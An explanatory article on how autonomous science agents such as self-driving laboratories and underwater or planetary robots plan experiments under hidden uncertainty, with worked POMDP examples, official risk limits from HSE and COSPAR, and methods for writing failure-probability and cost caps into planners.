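# Autonomous science agents: planning experiments under uncertainty with limits on risk

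## What a science agent decides and what it cannot see

An autonomous science agent chooses experiments or measurements, has them carried out, and uses the results to choose the next ones. Some agents run self-driving laboratories, where automated equipment performs the experiments that software selects. Others steer vehicles, such as an underwater robot searching for hot springs on the sea floor or a rover choosing which rock to drill. The field combines robotics and experimental design with the mathematics of planning under uncertainty, which goes back to the 1960s. The agent's choices carry risk because some actions can injure people, wreck equipment or end a mission, and it has to choose without knowing everything that determines the outcome.

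In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system, in 1990. King later helped build two "robot scientists", Adam and Eve. Adam tested hypotheses about yeast genes. Eve screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery, and King regards it as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. Many newer agents use a large language model to propose the steps, but the loop around the model is much the same.

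### The experimental loop

The agent chooses an action, equipment or people run it, instruments return an observation, and the agent updates its beliefs before choosing again. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* that the actions available to the agent depend on its history, which matters for risk. For example, an agent that has used up a sample can't measure it another way.

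*An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine* (Leonov, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a chemistry robot from the University of Glasgow with seven sensors that monitor the reaction continuously and a programming language that lets a procedure change while it runs. The robot scaled up a strongly heat-releasing oxidation tenfold, detected when reactions had finished and caught critical hardware failures. It also improved reactions from one run to the next, using in-line instruments to analyse the product and software to choose new conditions, which raised yields by up to 50%. The robot therefore works in two loops, an inner one that keeps a single reaction on course and an outer one that decides which reaction conditions to try next.

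Sentry, an underwater vehicle, is an example of a field agent. In November 2021, a research ship sent it down in the Gulf of California to find and map hydrothermal plumes, the clouds of warm, mineral-rich water that rise from vents in the sea floor. Preston, Michel and colleagues (2022) explain why this is hard in *Robotic Planning under Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Environments for Expeditionary Science*. A plume has a narrow, chemically rich stem above the vent and a vast thin layer higher up where the water stops rising, and tides and turbulence keep moving both. The vehicle measures only the water it passes through. Most research robots follow a preset back-and-forth "lawnmower" pattern and can miss a short-lived target. Sentry's planning software forecast where plume water was likely to be, then fitted the survey patterns to that forecast and to the limits of the vehicle and ship.

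### What stays hidden

In both cases the outcome of an action depends on a hidden state, meaning facts that the agent cannot observe directly. For the chemistry robot, the most serious of these facts is whether a mixture can run away, which happens when heat from the reaction speeds it up and makes it release more heat. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, puts heat-releasing reactions that can run away in its most severe hazard category.

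Routine details can matter just as much. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety review for automated synthesis, describes a step that transfers 120.5 mL of a reagent solution by syringe. At the specified concentration of 0.48 moles per litre, that volume delivers the 0.058 moles the reaction needs. At 0.20 moles per litre, it delivers 0.024 moles, about 42% of the target. If the batch certificate omits the concentration, the same command may be right or badly wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the command alone.

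Instruments also have hidden states. King writes a measurement schematically as $z = g(q, s, e) + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is the signal, $q$ the quantity of interest, $s$ the state of the instrument, $e$ the environment and $\varepsilon$ the error. The agent must estimate $q$ from $z$, but sensor drift can change $s$ without warning. Similarly, a robot told to dispense 100 µl may dispense some other volume because of a blockage or a calibration fault. The agent can sometimes infer the instrument's state. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) gives the example of a scanning microscope whose control software infers the state of the tip from the measurements and then corrects it. Other problems go undetected. According to *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on risk checks for robotic chemists, a mobile laboratory robot with laser rangefinders and force sensors cannot use them to detect a small spill, a vial on the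 floor or a contaminated glove.

In a plume survey, the hidden state includes the location of the plume's stem and the strength of the current. The vehicle's own position is also hidden, because satellite navigation signals do not reach it underwater. A rover about to drill can see the surface of a rock but has to guess the composition underneath.

Some hidden quantities stay fixed, such as the concentration in a sealed bottle, which a single good measurement largely determines. Others change over time as plumes move, reagents age and instruments drift, so what the agent has learned about them becomes outdated, and its uncertainty grows again while it is measuring other things.

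### Writing the problem down

The standard mathematical model of acting in steps when the state is hidden is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into AI. It has six parts:

- states $s$, each a full description of the facts that matter, such as "the mixture is unstable and the cooling works";
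- actions $a$, such as heating the flask, running a test or stopping;
- observations $o$, such as a temperature reading or a spectrum;
- a transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$;
- an observation model $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of seeing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s, a)$, a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$.

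Since the agent doesn't know the state, it works with a belief $b$, a probability for every possible state. After each action and observation it computes a new belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for what the action may have changed. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to the states that made the observation likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

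Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief contains everything useful in the agent's past, so the agent can discard the raw history. But the belief gives the true odds only if the transition and observation models are correct.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief or history of observations. Unlike a fixed list of steps, it covers what to do after either a good or a bad reading. The horizon is the number of future actions that the plan covers, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon. The horizon's length affects whether a test is useful. An agent with ten actions left can use one for a test and apply the result to the other nine, but a test on the last action comes too late to improve any decision.

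Chen and colleagues think many laboratories can do without the full model. When each experiment is one expensive, self-contained query, choosing the best next query is good enough. Planning several steps ahead is worthwhile in multi-stage syntheses, where effects arrive late and some cannot be reversed. King is more sceptical about borrowing the terms agent, state and reward from reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward), because experiments can take weeks and have consequences that a single reward number does not capture. King thinks the closest match to scientific method is active learning, in which a program picks the data that will most improve its model.

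That position is reasonable if experiments only provide information. Once an experiment can also damage the apparatus, the planner needs something like the transition model, which standard active learning lacks. A more awkward problem is assigning the model's numerical values. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formulates a laboratory as a POMDP whose hidden state includes temperatures, concentrations and device queues, but the current implementation leaves the transition and reward models unspecified. The POMDP helps organise the problem, but nobody can compute a risk from it yet.

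### A worked example

Take an invented case. An agent wants to make a large batch of a new mixture, and from experience with similar ones it gives a 10% probability that this one is unstable. It can first run a small calorimetry test, which measures the heat that a tiny sample gives off. The test flags 90% of unstable mixtures, and it also flags 5% of stable ones by mistake. For every 1,000 such mixtures, the expected counts are:

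| | Test flags | Test is clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Stable | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The result is clear for 865 of 1,000 mixtures, or 86.5% of the time. Ten of those 865 are unstable, so a clear result lowers the probability of instability from 10% to about 1.2%. A flag raises it to 90 out of 135, or about 67%. Bayes' rule gives the same figures. The sum in the formula is trivial here because testing a separate sample doesn't change the mixture.

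People tend to find the second number surprisingly low. The test wrongly flags only one stable mixture in twenty, but a third of its flags are false alarms because stable mixtures outnumber unstable ones nine to one.

If the agent repeats the test and the second result is independent of the first, two clear results bring the probability down to about 0.12%. But the results may well not be independent. If the test misses some mixtures because the hazard comes from an impurity that only the large batch will contain, it will miss them the second time too, and the agent will have lowered its estimate tenfold for no reason. King notes that repetition reduces random error but not systematic bias, and recommends a second instrument that works on a different physical principle.

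### Paying to find out

The calorimetry test is worth running only because the agent can act differently depending on the result. If the agent scales up the mixtures that pass and discards those that fail, 10 unstable mixtures per 1,000 tested reach the large vessel instead of 100, but 45 good ones are thrown away. The test itself produces no product and doesn't make the mixture any safer. Averaged over both possible results, the probability of instability is still exactly 10%.

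In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) define the value of information at a belief as the expected reward of the best policy that uses observations minus the expected reward of the best policy that ignores them. They trace this line of work to Ronald Howard in 1966. The value is never negative, since an agent can always ignore an observation. But it doesn't include the reward the agent gives up to get the observation, so a test is worth running only if its value exceeds that loss. The definition also explains why reducing uncertainty is not a goal in itself. If two results would leave the agent with very different beliefs but the same best next action, telling them apart doesn't improve the decision.

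Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between gathering information and acting with a small puzzle. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the one with the tiger. Each time it listens, it loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly with 85% probability. Opening a door at random yields −45 points on average. Opening the door away from the sound yields an average of −6.5 after hearing the tiger once, and about +6.7 after hearing it twice on the same side. When the agent can keep playing indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If its hearing is only 65% reliable, the required difference rises to five.

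Listening is unusual because it only gathers information. Most actions in science both change the world and reveal something about it. Drilling a rock, for example, shows what is inside and wears down the drill. Kaelbling and colleagues treat this as normal and don't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Their example is a robot that learns it has entered a dead end by crashing into the wall.

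### Beliefs about whole curves

One probability is enough to describe uncertainty about whether a mixture is stable. Often, however, the unknown is a curve, such as how yield depends on temperature, or a field, such as the concentration of a chemical across a stretch of sea. A common tool for these cases is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible curves or fields that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty at every setting. It assigns the values at any group of settings a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two settings vary together, which is usually more strongly when the settings are closer.

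Suppose an agent expects a yield of 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and its kernel gives a correlation of 0.8 between the yields at 60 °C and 65 °C. It measures the yield at 60 °C, with negligible error, and gets 60%. The prediction for 65 °C rises to 58%, and its standard deviation falls from 10 points to 6. The prediction for 120 °C hardly changes, because the kernel gives it almost no correlation with 60 °C. This is the same Bayesian update as in the calorimetry example, applied to every temperature at once. Bayesian optimisation, the most common way for self-driving laboratories to choose experiments, usually starts from a model of this kind.

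The kernel is an assumption, and a wrong one produces misplaced confidence. *Information-Guided Robotic Maximum Seek-and-Sample in Partially Observable Continuous Environments* (Flaspohler, Preston and colleagues, 2019) presents PLUMES, a planner that sends a robot to find and sample the highest point of an unknown field, such as the source of an oil spill. PLUMES models the field with a Gaussian process, and it collected more valuable samples than the best existing planners in simulations and field trials. But Preston and colleagues report difficulty training such a model on a moving plume while also using it to steer. For the 2021 expedition, they switched to a simplified physical model of plumes, with unknowns such as vent temperature and tidal current. They warn that a planner too confident in a wrong model can send the vehicle on a route that misses the plume entirely.

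### Losses that end the learning

Every experiment uses reagents and instrument time, and some experiments fail. These drawbacks are easy to include in a POMDP, where the modeller subtracts a penalty for them from the reward.

Lost equipment and injuries are different because nobody can undo them and because they stop the agent from learning more. *ChemTriage*, by Zhang and colleagues, contrasts chemistry with software, where a system can often roll back a bad action, whereas a chemical reaction cannot be taken back once it has happened. If a reactor is destroyed, the agent loses every experiment it would have run there. If an underwater vehicle never surfaces, its unsent data is lost, and an injury can close a laboratory.

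A model can easily leave out permanent failure, as the tiger puzzle does. The puzzle resets whenever the agent opens a door, even if the tiger was behind it. The agent then loses 100 points, which it can earn back by opening ten good doors. To model a real laboratory, the designer has to add failure states, which are states that break a safety requirement, such as a collision, a runaway reaction or a lost vehicle. If a failure is final, the model must not let the agent recover from it. Small risks then add up. Suppose the agent in the calorimetry example scales up only mixtures that tested clear, and that any unstable one destroys the reactor. If each batch carries a risk of about 1.2%, the reactor has about an even chance of surviving 60 batches.

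Even when the model includes failure states, someone has to decide how much an injury weighs against a discovery. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes choosing the experiment that maximises expected usefulness plus expected information, minus weighted terms for cost and risk. Under a rule like that, a promising enough experiment can outweigh any fixed penalty, and the person standing next to the reactor has no say in how the risk is weighted. This is a large part of the case for capping the execution risk, the probability that a policy ever reaches a failure state within the horizon, separately from the reward. For hazardous or irreversible actions, King would go further and require a human to authorise each one, with safety interlocks that the planner cannot physically override.

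## The harms that laboratory and field work must limit

The right numerical cap on execution risk depends on what can go wrong and who would bear the loss. Laboratory and field work can injure people, release toxic substances, damage equipment, ruin an irreplaceable sample, contaminate the study site, lose a vehicle, or use up the budget. Safety practice limits these harms in three ways. A fixed limit is a value that a measurable quantity, such as pressure or gas concentration, must not pass. A probability limit caps the probability of an accident over a stated period. A loss budget allows losses to add up as long as the total stays acceptable.

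The form of a limit doesn't determine whether a good enough result can justify exceeding it. Some probability limits are absolute, while the head of a laboratory can raise some budgets with an email.

### Injury and toxic release

Laboratories mostly use fixed limits for toxic and flammable substances. An occupational exposure limit caps the concentration of a substance in the air that workers breathe, usually averaged over a shift or several minutes. A flammable vapour can't ignite in air below a concentration called the lower flammable limit, and safety rules stop the work well below it. Hydrogen's lower flammable limit is about 4% by volume, so a rule that allowed a quarter of that would stop the work at about 1%.

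A fixed limit works well when the harm begins only above some threshold. The radiation guidance for the *Enforcement management model (EMM)* of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates harms that have a threshold from harms that don't. Above a threshold dose, radiation can redden the skin or, at worst, kill by radiation poisoning. The threshold varies considerably from person to person, but a limit set far enough below it prevents the harm. Fatal cancer has no threshold, because any whole-body dose raises the chance of it. Setting a dose limit therefore means deciding how high a chance of cancer to accept.

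When the agent can't observe a quantity directly, even a threshold becomes a limit on probability, and someone has to decide what chance of exceeding the threshold is acceptable. Suppose a gas sensor reads 60% of the exposure limit, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of the limit, and the agent has no other information. The limit is two standard deviations above the reading, so there is about a 2.3% chance that the true concentration is already over it.

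HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives numerical guidelines for the annual risk of death. HSE treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the ceiling is 1 in 10,000. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. It admits that the ceilings "rarely bite". In British construction, for example, the rate in 1999/2000 was 1 death per 21,438 workers.

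Between the ceiling and one in a million, an employer must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, puts the value of preventing one death in 2008 at about £1.65 million. It also mentions a suggestion that employers spend up to ten times the benefit when the risk is near the ceiling.

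Suppose a blast shield would cut one worker's risk of death by 1 in 20,000 a year for ten years. That would prevent 0.0005 deaths on average, a benefit valued at £825. With the factor of ten, the employer would have to install the shield unless it cost more than £8,250. If the risk were above the ceiling, the employer would have to reduce it almost regardless of cost.

### Contaminating the place under study

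A spacecraft can carry living microbes to the place it is meant to study. If they grew in the ocean beneath the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, a later mission might find life there and be unable to tell whether it came from Earth. The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR, 2026) publishes a voluntary policy to prevent such contamination. *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021) sets out NASA's own rules, which are binding on its employees.

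A team planning a mission to Europa or Saturn's moon Enceladus must show that the chance of introducing a living Earth organism into an environment where it could grow is below 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 years. COSPAR counts any environment warmer than −28 °C as one where growth is possible, because no known Earth organism can multiply below that temperature.

The National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012) traces the figure of 1 in 10,000 to a 1964 COSPAR resolution. The period it covers has changed since then. A 2000 report applied it to contamination of Europa's ocean at any time in the future. COSPAR now uses a 1,000-year period that began at the start of this century, so a mission arriving in 2100 would need to cover only the remaining 900 years or so. For Mars, the period is 50 years and restarts with each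 launch.

The length of time a limit covers can decide whether a mission meets it. According to an analysis that COSPAR cites, material from a spacecraft that crashed on Jupiter's moon Ganymede would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warm enough for microbes. Because the limit covers only 1,000 years, the team doesn't have to work out what would happen after the material got there, as it would if the limit had no end date.

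A probability limit suits this harm because the damage may happen centuries after the mission ends, when no sensor will be there to detect it. The *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) describes a model that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built to check its Europa Clipper spacecraft against the limit. A single living microbe in liquid water counts as contamination. Models of this kind multiply the probabilities along a chain of events. If the chance of hitting Europa is 1%, the chance that a microbe survives the crash and reaches water must also stay below 1%. A team can therefore meet the limit with a cleaner spacecraft or a safer orbit.

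The inputs are the weak point in calculating the probability that a spacecraft will contaminate an ocean. According to *Protecting ocean worlds* (2022), NASA assembled experts in 2018 to examine the inputs for Europa Clipper, including the radiation and how fast Europa's surface turns over. The calculated probability is no more reliable than those judgements, because nobody will ever be able to check it against a count of contaminated oceans.

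Mars missions can use a fixed limit instead. NASA lets an ordinary lander qualify either with a calculated probability below 1 in 10,000 or with at most 500,000 heat-resistant bacterial spores on the whole lander. COSPAR explains that the spore limits came from an attempt to reach a probability of 1 in 10,000. Engineers can measure the spore count, unlike the probability, by culturing samples from the spacecraft before launch.

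COSPAR also designates "special regions" on Mars, where Earth microbes would likely multiply. A rover can enter one only if it has at most 30 spores on its surfaces, or on the parts that will touch the region. A rover with only the standard cleaning has to stay out, whatever the scientific value of the site. Its route planner can mark the region as off-limits without calculating anything about microbes.

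### Per year, per mission and per action

The official limits cover very different periods:

| Event | Highest acceptable probability | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | One person for a year |
| Death of a member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | One person for a year |
| Accident that kills 50 or more people (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 | One major industrial activity for a year |
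| Living microbe reaches habitable water on Europa or Enceladus (NASA) | Below 1 in 10,000 | One mission, for 1,000 years |
| Flyby craft or orbiter hits Mars (COSPAR) | 1 in 100, then 1 in 20 | First 20 years after launch, then years 20 to 50 |
| Part of a launch vehicle hits Mars (COSPAR) | 1 in 10,000 | 50 years after launch |

None of these limits applies to a single action, but a science agent chooses one action at a time. Suppose a laboratory mistakenly applied HSE's annual ceiling to each experiment, allowing each one a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the operator. After 250 such experiments in a year, the operator's risk of death would be about 22%. To stay within the actual limit of 1 in 1,000 per year, the average experiment could carry a risk of only about 1 in 250,000, even if nothing else at work could kill the operator.

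Mistakes like this seem to be common. The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues say that industry widely uses HSE's figures, and they criticise the results in the title of their paper, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

A limit on the risk of each mission doesn't limit the total risk, because it doesn't restrict the number of missions. A hundred missions to Europa, each exactly at the limit, would together have about a 1% chance of contaminating it. An agent that gets a new risk allowance for every experiment has the same problem. Someone has to set a total for the whole campaign and deduct each experiment's risk from it.

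### Samples and equipment

Losing a sample or an instrument mostly harms its owners, so they usually choose the limit on such losses themselves. Manufacturers set fixed limits for equipment, such as a pump's maximum pressure, because exceeding them can cause sudden failure. Below those limits, wear and breakage are running costs, and a cost budget handles them well because the laboratory can buy replacements.

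An irreplaceable sample fits a budget less easily, since no later saving makes up for its loss. Researchers can divide it and hold some back, which limits what any one mistake can destroy. If they can't divide it, they have to decide what probability of losing it they will accept. Safety on Earth still comes before the sample. COSPAR's policy covers spacecraft that bring back material from a world that might harbour life. If the container may have leaked and nobody can sterilise the sample, the mission should abandon the sample, however valuable it is, and keep the spacecraft away from Earth and the Moon.

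Good design can remove some hazards before the planner has to account for them. British regulations on hazardous substances require employers to first try to avoid the substance or replace it with a safer one. Containment and ventilation come next, and protective clothing is the last resort.

*Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois that applies similar thinking to its samples. The laboratory looks for solvents in which the charged molecules of a flow battery stay stable. Many of these molecules react with oxygen, so a small air leak destroys them and makes a good solvent look like a bad one.

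The team tried several methods before it found one that was airtight and fast. Hand-sealed glass tubes kept air out for weeks, but measuring 15 combinations took four months. A gas chromatograph, which separates and measures the products of a reaction, could sample automatically, but its needle pierced the seals and let air in, even under a nitrogen-filled canopy. The team then tried a plate reader, which tracks the colour of hundreds of small wells at once. It filled a plate in a glovebox, sealed it with film and measured it outside, but air seeped through the film and the solutions bleached from the top down.

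The laboratory eventually put the plate reader in a nitrogen-filled glovebox. The box keeps oxygen out, so the software can propose a solvent without estimating how likely air is to ruin the test. With two readers, the laboratory could process 768 samples a week.

The glovebox protects the samples and the data, and Robertson and colleagues don't present it as protection for people. It adds a hazard, because nitrogen leaking into a small closed room can displace the oxygen. It also didn't protect against the solvents, one of which, a common ingredient of paints and varnishes, damaged a polystyrene plate almost immediately. Glass-coated plates solved that problem, but the team warns that they may be too expensive for long campaigns.

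### Vehicles and budgets

The natural way to limit the loss of a vehicle is to cap its probability. Every launch carries some risk, and an operator with only one vehicle can't spread the loss over a fleet. The owner therefore accepts some chance of losing the vehicle on a mission. Engineers estimate that chance from past faults and expert judgement. The acceptable probability depends on how hard the vehicle would be to replace and what the mission might find.

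A crash can break two limits at once. If an orbiter hits Europa, its owner loses the spacecraft, and the owner may have accepted a risk of several per cent of that loss to get better data. The same crash could also contaminate the ocean, and the owner is not free to set the limit on that risk. The planner has to check the risk of a crash against both limits, and the stricter one will usually determine the route.

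A cost budget suits money, reagents and instrument time, because the amount each action will use is roughly known in advance and light use one week can make up for heavy use in another. In the Argonne study, staff had to buy more than half of the roughly 150 chemicals, often from small suppliers. Machine learning found good candidates only two to three times as fast as a well-designed random trial, and that advantage shrank as the untested chemicals ran out. The team stopped while still finding promising solvents, because each new one took too much effort.

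Some budgets also need a fixed reserve. A laboratory that runs out of solvent can order more and wait, but an operator whose underwater vehicle runs out of battery power at depth may lose the vehicle.

### Accidents in self-driving laboratories

There is little published evidence on accidents in self-driving laboratories. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares these laboratories with driverless cars and warns of potential accidents "that range from near-misses to catastrophic failures". *Safe-SDL* proposes safety boundaries and control mechanisms for laboratories run by AI. The warning and the proposed controls don't show how often accidents happen, which we would need to know to limit their probability.

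Robertson and colleagues report one mishap to stress the importance of safety checks. Their liquid-handling robot was misaligned with the narrow wells of a plate, and it picked up the whole plate when it moved off to collect more liquid. A better choice of experiment would not have prevented this, because the cause was mechanical. The chemistry robot from Glasgow also detected critical hardware failures while it was running. Evidence from two laboratories is limited, but it suggests that a risk model covering only the chemistry would miss some of the ways experiments go wrong.

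A low accident count so far wouldn't be very reassuring either. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, observe that today's systems have limited capabilities or that their owners deploy them conservatively to reduce risk. A good record with mild chemistry is weak evidence of how the same robots would perform with explosive or highly toxic materials. Estimating an accident rate would require laboratories to publish their accidents and near-misses, together with the number of runs and the hazards involved. Until they do this routinely, anyone who sets a failure probability for a planner will depend heavily on equipment data, chemical knowledge and judgement.

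### What a planner may trade

HSE describes two opposite ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. One assumes that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so it sets a maximum risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. The other compares the benefit of each safety measure with its cost.

HSE criticizes both approaches. A strict maximum can force people to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, which wastes money. A pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Li's rule for choosing experiments also lacks a limit, because it only subtracts a weighted penalty for risk from the expected gain. HSE's own system combines the two approaches by setting a maximum risk and weighing costs against benefits below it.

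The same combination makes sense for a science agent. The ceiling should protect people who have not agreed to risk harm for a discovery. They include the operator, the neighbours, future researchers who need an uncontaminated Europa, and everyone on Earth if a returned sample is dangerous. The agent can weigh risks to its owner's instruments, samples, vehicle and money against scientific reward, since the owner also gets the benefit. The ceiling still applies when the same event threatens both the owner's property and other people, such as a reactor bursting beside someone.

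The planner also can't trade away good practice, which HSE expects employers to follow whatever their own risk estimate. A planner that calculates a tiny risk from working outside the fume cupboard must still use it, which is sensible when the calculation may be wrong.

People can still change these limits. COSPAR's 2026 policy, for example, changed the test for concern about icy worlds from the presence of water to temperature. But if a planner could raise its own limits whenever an experiment looked promising, they would not effectively constrain it.

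If a planner's only limit on risk is a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, it will use the whole allowance whenever extra risk brings extra reward. HSE expects employers to keep reducing risk below the ceiling for as long as reasonable measures remain. To reproduce this, a designer has to set a ceiling and also penalize the planner for the risk that remains below it, much as the employer had to put a price on the blast shield.

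## Ways to write a risk limit into a plan

A risk limit affects a plan only if it is part of the planning problem. A designer can subtract a penalty for risk from the reward, cap the average loss, or cap the execution risk. Other methods let the cap rise with the expected scientific reward, or limit the average loss in the worst cases. An agent with the same beliefs may choose different experiments depending on the method.

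### One mixture, three plans

The calorimetry example is small enough to work through by hand. As before, 100 in every 1,000 new mixtures are unstable, and the test clears 865, including ten unstable ones. Suppose that scaling up an unstable mixture causes a runaway half the time. A run without a runaway is worth 10 units, a runaway is worth nothing, and the test costs 1 unit. The agent has three sensible plans:

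| Plan | Risk of a runaway | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Run at once | 5% | 9.5 |
| Test, and run only if clear | 0.5% | 7.6 |
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 |

If the agent runs 1,000 mixtures without testing them, 50 run away, which leaves 950 good batches. If it tests them first, five run away, but it gets only 860 good batches and has to do 1,000 tests.

With no limit on risk, the agent runs the experiment immediately, without testing first. Testing would cut the risk tenfold, but it would lower the expected value by 1.9 units.

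### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest way to change that choice is to make a runaway cost something. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, write the adjusted reward in essentially this form:

$$\hat{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) - M\,P(\text{failure} \mid s,a)$$

$M$ is the number of units the agent loses if it fails. Any ordinary planner can maximise the adjusted reward, which is the main attraction of this method.

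In the example, running at once is now worth $9.5 - 0.05M$ and testing first is worth $7.6 - 0.005M$. The agent tests first if $M$ is between about 42 and 1,520. Above 1,520, it does nothing, because even a mixture that passed the test isn't worth the risk. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) proves more generally that when the penalty for failure grows without limit, the best policy is the one with the lowest risk. In a laboratory, that often means running no experiments.

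Designers can't tell from a limit of 1% that $M$ has to be above 42, so they have to search for a suitable value. Ayton and Williams describe a method that solves the planning problem repeatedly, lowering $M$ for as long as the resulting policies stay within the limit. The required value also depends on the rewards. If a good batch were worth 100 units, $M$ would have to be above 222 for the agent to test. With a penalty of 50, the agent would test a mixture worth 10 units but skip the test for one worth 100, although the danger to the operator is the same.

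Sometimes no penalty makes the agent choose the best plan within the risk limit. Suppose the laboratory has time for only one test, either calorimetry or a cheaper test that costs 0.5 units and flags 80% of unstable mixtures and 10% of stable ones. Running only the mixtures that the cheaper test clears has a risk of 1% and a value of 7.7. Under a 1% limit, this is the best available plan, slightly ahead of calorimetry. But no value of $M$ makes the agent choose it, because running at once scores higher whenever $M$ is below 45 and calorimetry scores higher whenever $M$ is above 20. Ayton and Williams give a similar example and credit Undurti and How with showing in 2010 that such cases exist.

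### Capping the average cost

An expected-cost constraint keeps costs separate from the reward. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} C(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \hat{c}$$

where $C$ is the cost of each action and $\hat{c}$ is the budget. The cost can be in litres of solvent or hours of battery life, and nobody has to convert it into units of scientific reward. A planner can also have several budgets at once.

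The constraint limits only the average over everything that might happen from the start. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A rover has to drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B is certainly clear. The damage budget is 5 units, and the rover's sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

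Suppose the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A. The probability of rocks rises to 80% and the expected damage to 8 units, well over the budget of 5. The optimal policy still sends the rover into tunnel A, because the expected damage would have been only 2 units if the sensor had indicated clear ground, and the two cases average exactly 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

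The plan also loses its advantage if the rover replans partway through. In a simplified version of the problem, always taking tunnel A has an expected reward of 12, against 10 for committing to tunnel B at the start. A rover that replans with the same budget after a bad reading switches to tunnel B. On average, it then earns less than if it had chosen tunnel B at the start.

Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the budget at every belief the agent might reach. If we ignore discounting, the rule is

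$$W(h_t) + V_C(b_t) \le \hat{c}$$

where $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost of the actions taken so far and $V_C(b_t)$ is the expected cost of the rest of the plan. The rover can no longer use a lucky reading that it didn't get to justify the damage. In benchmark problems, Ho and colleagues found that self-destruction was common under the ordinary constraint, and that their version avoided it while earning competitive rewards.

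### Capping the probability of failure

A chance constraint limits the execution risk directly. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

$$er(b_0, \pi) \le \Delta$$

where $er(b_0, \pi)$ is the execution risk of policy $\pi$ from the starting belief $b_0$. In the calorimetry example, a $\Delta$ of 1% rules out running at once and makes the agent test, however much the batch is worth. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, point out that industries such as aviation often state their safety requirements as a target probability of failure. A designer can put that number straight into the planning problem without having to tune a penalty.

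Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, worked out how to calculate execution risk when the state is hidden, as part of an exact search method that they tested on autonomous science agents. The calculation is recursive:

$$er(b) = r(b,a) + \big(1 - r(b,a)\big)\sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a, \text{safe})\; er(b'_o)$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the probability that the next action causes a failure, and $b'_o$ is the belief after the agent has survived that action and seen observation $o$. The execution risk is the risk from the next action, plus the probability of surviving that action times the later risk given survival. The planner works backwards from the horizon, where the execution risk is zero because no actions remain.

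For the plan that tests first, the immediate risk is zero because the test can't cause a runaway. After a clear result, the mixture has a 1.16% chance of being unstable, so running it has a 0.58% risk of a runaway. After a flag, the agent stops. Clear results come up 86.5% of the time, so the plan's overall risk is 86.5% of 0.58%, or about 0.5%.

The words "given survival" matter. Suppose the agent skips the test and makes two batches of the same mixture, and an unstable mixture has an independent 50% chance of running away each time. The first batch has a 5% risk. If it goes well, the probability that the mixture is unstable falls from 10% to about 5.3%. The second batch then has a risk of about 2.6%, and the total risk is 7.5%. An agent that didn't learn from surviving the first batch would calculate a total of 9.75%.

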